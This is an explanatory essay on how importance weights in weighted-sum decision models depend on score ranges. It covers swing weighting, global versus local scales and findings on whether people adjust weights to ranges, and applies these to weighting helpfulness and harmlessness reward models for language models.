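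The range principle also explains the earlier case in which adding D, a very harmful response, moved the choice from B to A under min-max normalization. D made the harmlessness range four times as wide, so the equal weights should have become (0.2, 0.8). With those weights the totals are 0.80 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.80 for C, and B wins again. *Uses and Misuses of Multicriteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) in Environmental Decision Making* also warns planners that if the weights stay constant, the ranking of the options depends on how the criteria are scored.

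Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows how much can go wrong. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The buyer then compares three cars whose prices differ by only $200. The Accord is the best on everything except price. These are the totals when each criterion is normalized over the three cars:

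| Car | Price | Price weight 0.70 (no adjustment) | Price weight 0.51 (partial adjustment) | Price weight 0.18 (full adjustment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 3.0 | 4.9 | **8.2** |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | **7.0** | **5.1** | 1.8 |

The full adjustment assumes that the buyer had an $8,000 price range in mind when choosing a weight of 0.7. Without it, the buyer gets the worst car of the three to save $200, and a partial adjustment isn't enough to prevent this.

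### Asking about the swing

The usual remedy is to ask people about the range directly, in a procedure called swing weighting:

1. The person imagines an option that is at its worst level on every criterion.
2. They choose the one criterion they would most like to move to its best level, and give that move a rating of 100.
3. They rate the move from worst to best on each other criterion relative to that 100.
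4. The analyst divides each rating by their sum.

The British public spending guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) states that weights must not be based on importance alone. In its example of buying a family car, safety matters a great deal but should get a low weight if all the cars under review are about equally safe, because it then hardly helps the buyer choose between them.

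In the running example, helpfulness runs from 1 to 4 and harmlessness from 0 to 3. Suppose a user rates the helpfulness swing at 100 and the harmlessness swing at 80. The weights are (0.56, 0.44), and because the two ranges are equal, one point of helpfulness is worth 1.25 points of harmlessness. If D joins the set, the harmlessness swing becomes four times as large. A consistent user would now rate harmlessness at 100 and helpfulness at 31, which gives weights of (0.24, 0.76). One point of helpfulness is still worth 1.25 points of harmlessness, but anyone who saw only the two weight vectors would think the user had become much more cautious.

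### Four meanings of importance

When people call one quality more important than another, they may mean that a point on it is worth more, that its full range is worth more, that it accounts for more of the variation in the total, or that it ranks higher among their general priorities. A quality can be more important in one of these senses and less important in another. In the example below, a user scores a large set of responses on three uncorrelated qualities. Brevity is scored from 0 to 1, and the other two are scored from 0 to 10.

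| | Value per point | Range | Value of full swing | Spread | Share of variation in total | General priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | 8 | **16** | 1.0 | 26% | 2nd |
| Harmlessness | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 15% | **1st** |
| Brevity | **10** | 0.8 | 8 | 0.3 | **59%** | 3rd |

The four measures rank the qualities in four different orders, but the user hasn't contradicted themselves. Harmlessness can be the user's top priority in general and still make little difference here, because all of these responses are about equally harmless.

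The value per point determines the trade-off rate, which *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) calls a value trade-off. Rankings by value per point depend on the units. If the developer scored brevity from 0 to 100 instead, a point of brevity would be worth 0.1, and brevity would drop from first place to last. The value of a full swing depends on which responses are in the set, but not on the units.

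The share of variation is the squared correlation between one quality's scores and the total. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, use a more general version of this measure to study public league tables. They point out that experts sometimes set the weights for such tables by dividing 100 tokens among the indicators, giving more to the more important ones. But the ratio of two weights is a rate of substitution, which can be a poor guide to influence. In the 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, recruiters' opinions had a weight of 0.10 and the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 0.20. Yet a straight-line fit on recruiters' opinions explained 45% of the variation in the total score, while one on the teacher-student ratio explained 19%. Recruiters' opinions probably explained so much because they tended to agree with academics'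 opinions, which had a weight of 0.40.

Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, correct this mismatch by standardizing the indicators and multiplying the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix. Each indicator's correlation with the total is then exactly proportional to its intended weight. This suits someone who wants to control what drives an index, but it can badly misrepresent a preference. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of 0.6, and a developer wants their correlations with the total to be in the ratio 2 to 1. The method gives coefficients in the ratio 1.4 to −0.2. The system would then penalize harmlessness, because its correlation with helpfulness would otherwise make it correlate too strongly with the total. Paruolo and colleagues found that in most of the indices they studied, no set of non-negative weights could produce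 the stated importances.

All of this assumes a weighted sum. *Interpretation of criteria weights in multicriteria decision making* (1999) stresses that weights mean different things under different rules for combining scores. For example, if a system raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, weights of 2 and 1 mean that a 1% gain on the first score offsets a loss of about 2% on the second.

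### Do people adjust their weights to the range?

When an attribute's range changes, people mostly don't adjust its weight, or don't adjust it enough. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt told 34 students about an experimenter who was comparing three cars by fuel economy and vehicle weight. Fuel economy ran from 10 to 30 miles per gallon, and the experimenter considered it twice as important as vehicle weight. A discovery then doubled every car's fuel economy, but the normalized scores stayed at 0, 50 and 100. Because the range had doubled, the ratio of the importance weights should have gone from 2 to 4. Twenty-four of the students said that the importance weights shouldn't change, and only five gave the exact answer.

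Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people for weights. Direct ratings of importance did not respond to the attribute's range. Swing weights and trade-off questions did, but less than the range principle requires. On an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment), Monat reports 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. Fischer treats the range principle as the standard of rationality, so all three results count as errors.

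Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt are more forgiving, noting that people can usually rank considerations by importance before they have seen any options. This suggests that people already have a plausible set of options and ranges in mind. If so, someone who keeps the same weights after a few options are added or removed may be acting sensibly, because the options they had in mind haven't changed.

This justifies keeping the weights but not the resulting totals. A person who judges fuel economy against cars in general can reasonably keep the same weight when three particular cars improve. But then the scores must also be relative to cars in general, so the doubled figures should have received higher scores. In the experiment, the scores were renormalized to the new range, so combining them with a weight from the old range gives the wrong trade-off. A developer can correct this mismatch by changing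 either the weight or the score.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) also found some evidence against the idea of a plausible range. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, they report that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Monat replies that the test was unfair because von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people which endpoints they had in mind.

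The most relevant result for reward models comes from six experiments by Beattie and Baron in 1991, which Monat summarizes. In five of them, people's weights did not change with the range. They changed substantially in the sixth, which used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not relate to anything they knew. So people may hold steady weights for things like rent, where they know which values are high and which are low, but rely on the range they are shown when the numbers are unfamiliar. Few users know whether 3.2 is a good score from a harmlessness model, so we should expect their weights on such scores to depend heavily on which examples they see.

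A weight can be an inaccurate description of someone's values and still lead to the right choice most of the time. In another experiment, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight six attributes of apartments and of sites for gas plants, then weight them again after the range of one attribute had changed. Only 19 of 40 revised weights moved in the right direction. But the correct changes were small, and the students' weights selected a different option from the correct weights in only 3 of the 40 cases.

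### Fixing the range in advance

Monat proposes choosing a range that doesn't depend on the options, so that the weights don't have to change. This is called a global scale, while a local scale runs from the worst available option to the best. The car buyer might set the endpoints at $20,000 for a terrible price and $12,000 for an excellent one. The three prices then score between 4.9 and 5.1 out of 10 instead of between 0 and 10. If fuel economy has endpoints of 12 and 35 miles per gallon and the other two criteria keep their original 10-point ratings, the original weights give about 5.5 for the Accord, 5.0 for the Saturn and 4.9 for the Cavalier.

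Mathematically, this is the same as a local scale with fully adjusted weights, so the choice depends on which one people find easier to get right. Monat asked 42 people to weight the same criteria for three similar cars using both methods. With global scales and ratings of importance, all of them ranked the Saturn above the Cavalier. With local scales and swing weights, 14% ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn. The people whose rankings differed between the two methods had given the $200 price swing a median weight of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for everyone else. They seem not to have adjusted for the small range.

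However, Monat designed the comparison to expose the weakness of local scales and decided in advance which answer was correct. The Saturn cost $100 more than the Cavalier for one extra mile per gallon and one extra point of style, so a buyer who preferred to keep the $100 wasn't necessarily wrong.

By the range principle, the weight on any normalized score has to equal the value of its full swing, whoever chose the endpoints. The British guide uses swing weights with global scales for this reason. The combination therefore doesn't count the range twice, although Monat suspects it does. A plain rating of importance gives the right weight only if the person giving it happened to have the same endpoints in mind.

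People's endpoints can differ a lot. In Monat's experiment, the price that participants considered terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. With an excellent price of $18,000, the ranges would be $4,000 and $42,000, so the same weight would make a dollar count more than ten times as much for the person with the narrower range. Endpoints also move over time, so weights on a global scale persist only until the person's idea of good and bad changes. For example, one of Monat's colleagues considered 15 and 40 cents the best and worst prices for a gallon of petrol in 1973, and $1.25 and $4.00 decades later.

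### When is the reading stable?

For a weight to work as a lasting statement of what someone values, four things have to be true:

1. The score has units or anchors that the person understands.
2. The range stays fixed, or the weight changes with it.
3. Equal steps in the score are worth the same everywhere in the range.
4. Preferences are additive, so that a trade-off between two qualities doesn't depend on the level of another.

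Reward models trained on comparisons don't meet the first condition by default, because their units depend on how much annotators agree and on details of training. A rubric with a written description of each level comes closer to meeting it, because a user can read what separates a 2 from a 3.

The second condition also fails by default, because the observed range depends on the policy and the prompts. A developer can meet it by storing two example responses for each quality and prompt type, one barely acceptable and one excellent, and rescoring them whenever the reward model changes. The weight then stands for the value of moving from the barely acceptable example to the excellent one. The same examples also help with the first condition.

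Linearity of value in the score is a stronger assumption. The British guide has an example with a call centre, where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value and going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. One weight on the raw number of calls would be too low at the bottom of the range and too high at the top. There's no particular reason for a reward model's scores to be linear in what a user values. In Bradley-Terry units, raising annotator agreement from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 points and raising it from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, but a user might care much more about the first improvement.

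To correct for curvature, the guide suggests that the analyst ask for the level whose value is halfway between the worst and the best, then for the quarter points, and draw a curve through the answers. A developer could do the same by asking which of several responses is halfway in quality between the two stored examples. The weight would then apply to the value on the curve instead of the raw score.

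Additivity is the condition that reward models seem least likely to meet. Suppose a user prefers a long, complete answer to a short, partial one when both are accurate, but prefers the short one when both are full of mistakes, because it has less in it to mislead them. In a weighted sum, accuracy adds the same amount to both answers in each pair and cancels, so the sum ranks the same answer higher both times, and no weights can represent this user. The guide suggests listening for people who say "it depends" when asked about a trade-off, and redefining the criteria when they do. In this example, the developer could count only accurate content towards completeness.

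If there are only two qualities, there is no third one to vary, so the developer has to check instead whether the same gain in helpfulness is worth as much in a harmful response as in a harmless one. For many requests it isn't, since more detail in a dangerous answer may make it worse. Some developers already build this into their systems, as in the rule from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that gives no credit for helpfulness when the safety score is zero. The type of request matters too. A user might accept a large loss of detail for a safety warning on a question about medication but not on one about a recipe, so a single weight vector for both can only be a compromise.

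So a developer can largely meet the first two conditions with anchors and stored examples. The other two are facts about the user, which the developer has to test.

### Stating a preference with responses

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that one way out is to stop asking about importance, and ask instead how much more someone would like one step than another. With language models, a developer can go further and ask about actual text:

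1. Choose a prompt and a response such as A, which is complete but has no warning.
2. Write several versions that leave out the same small amount of detail and have better and better warnings.
3. Ask the user which is the first version they would prefer to A.
4. Score A and the versions on either side of the switch with the current reward models, and work out which weights fit.

Suppose the user prefers A, which scores (4, 0), to a version that scores (3, 1), but prefers a version that scores (3, 2) to A. One point of helpfulness is then worth between one and two points of harmlessness, so the helpfulness weight is between 0.5 and 0.67. If the user finds A and a version at (3, 1.5) equally good, one point of helpfulness is worth 1.5 points of harmlessness, and the weights are (0.6, 0.4).

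Suppose the developer makes the earlier version change, which doubled the helpfulness scores and halved the harmlessness scores. A now scores (8, 0) and the other response scores (6, 0.75). The user's statement that they are equally good still holds, because it was about two pieces of text that haven't changed. The ratio of the helpfulness weight to the harmlessness weight must therefore be 0.75/2 = 0.375, which gives (0.27, 0.73). The conversion produced the same weights, but this method doesn't require the developer to know the conversion factors. It works even when the new scores aren't an affine change of the old ones, although the resulting weights may then be right only for responses similar to these two.

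Repeating the exercise from a different starting point tests the last two conditions. If the user's switching point implies a ratio of 1.5 for detailed answers but 0.6 for near-refusals, then the value the user places on an answer isn't linear in the scores, or the user's preferences aren't additive. An average of the two ratios would misstate the user's preference for both kinds of answer, so the developer should transform the scores or use separate weights for different kinds of request.

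Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt warn that trade-off questions can be complex, hard to understand and unrealistic. Using real responses makes the questions more realistic, but writing the intermediate versions takes work, and a rewrite meant to improve only the warning may change other qualities too. Fischer found that trade-off questions gave more weight to the most important attribute than either direct ratings or swing weights did, so a developer shouldn't assume the answers are unbiased. A simple check is to work backwards from the weights. If a user has set a slider to (0.6, 0.4), the system can show them A and the version at (3, 1.5) and ask whether they find the two equally good.
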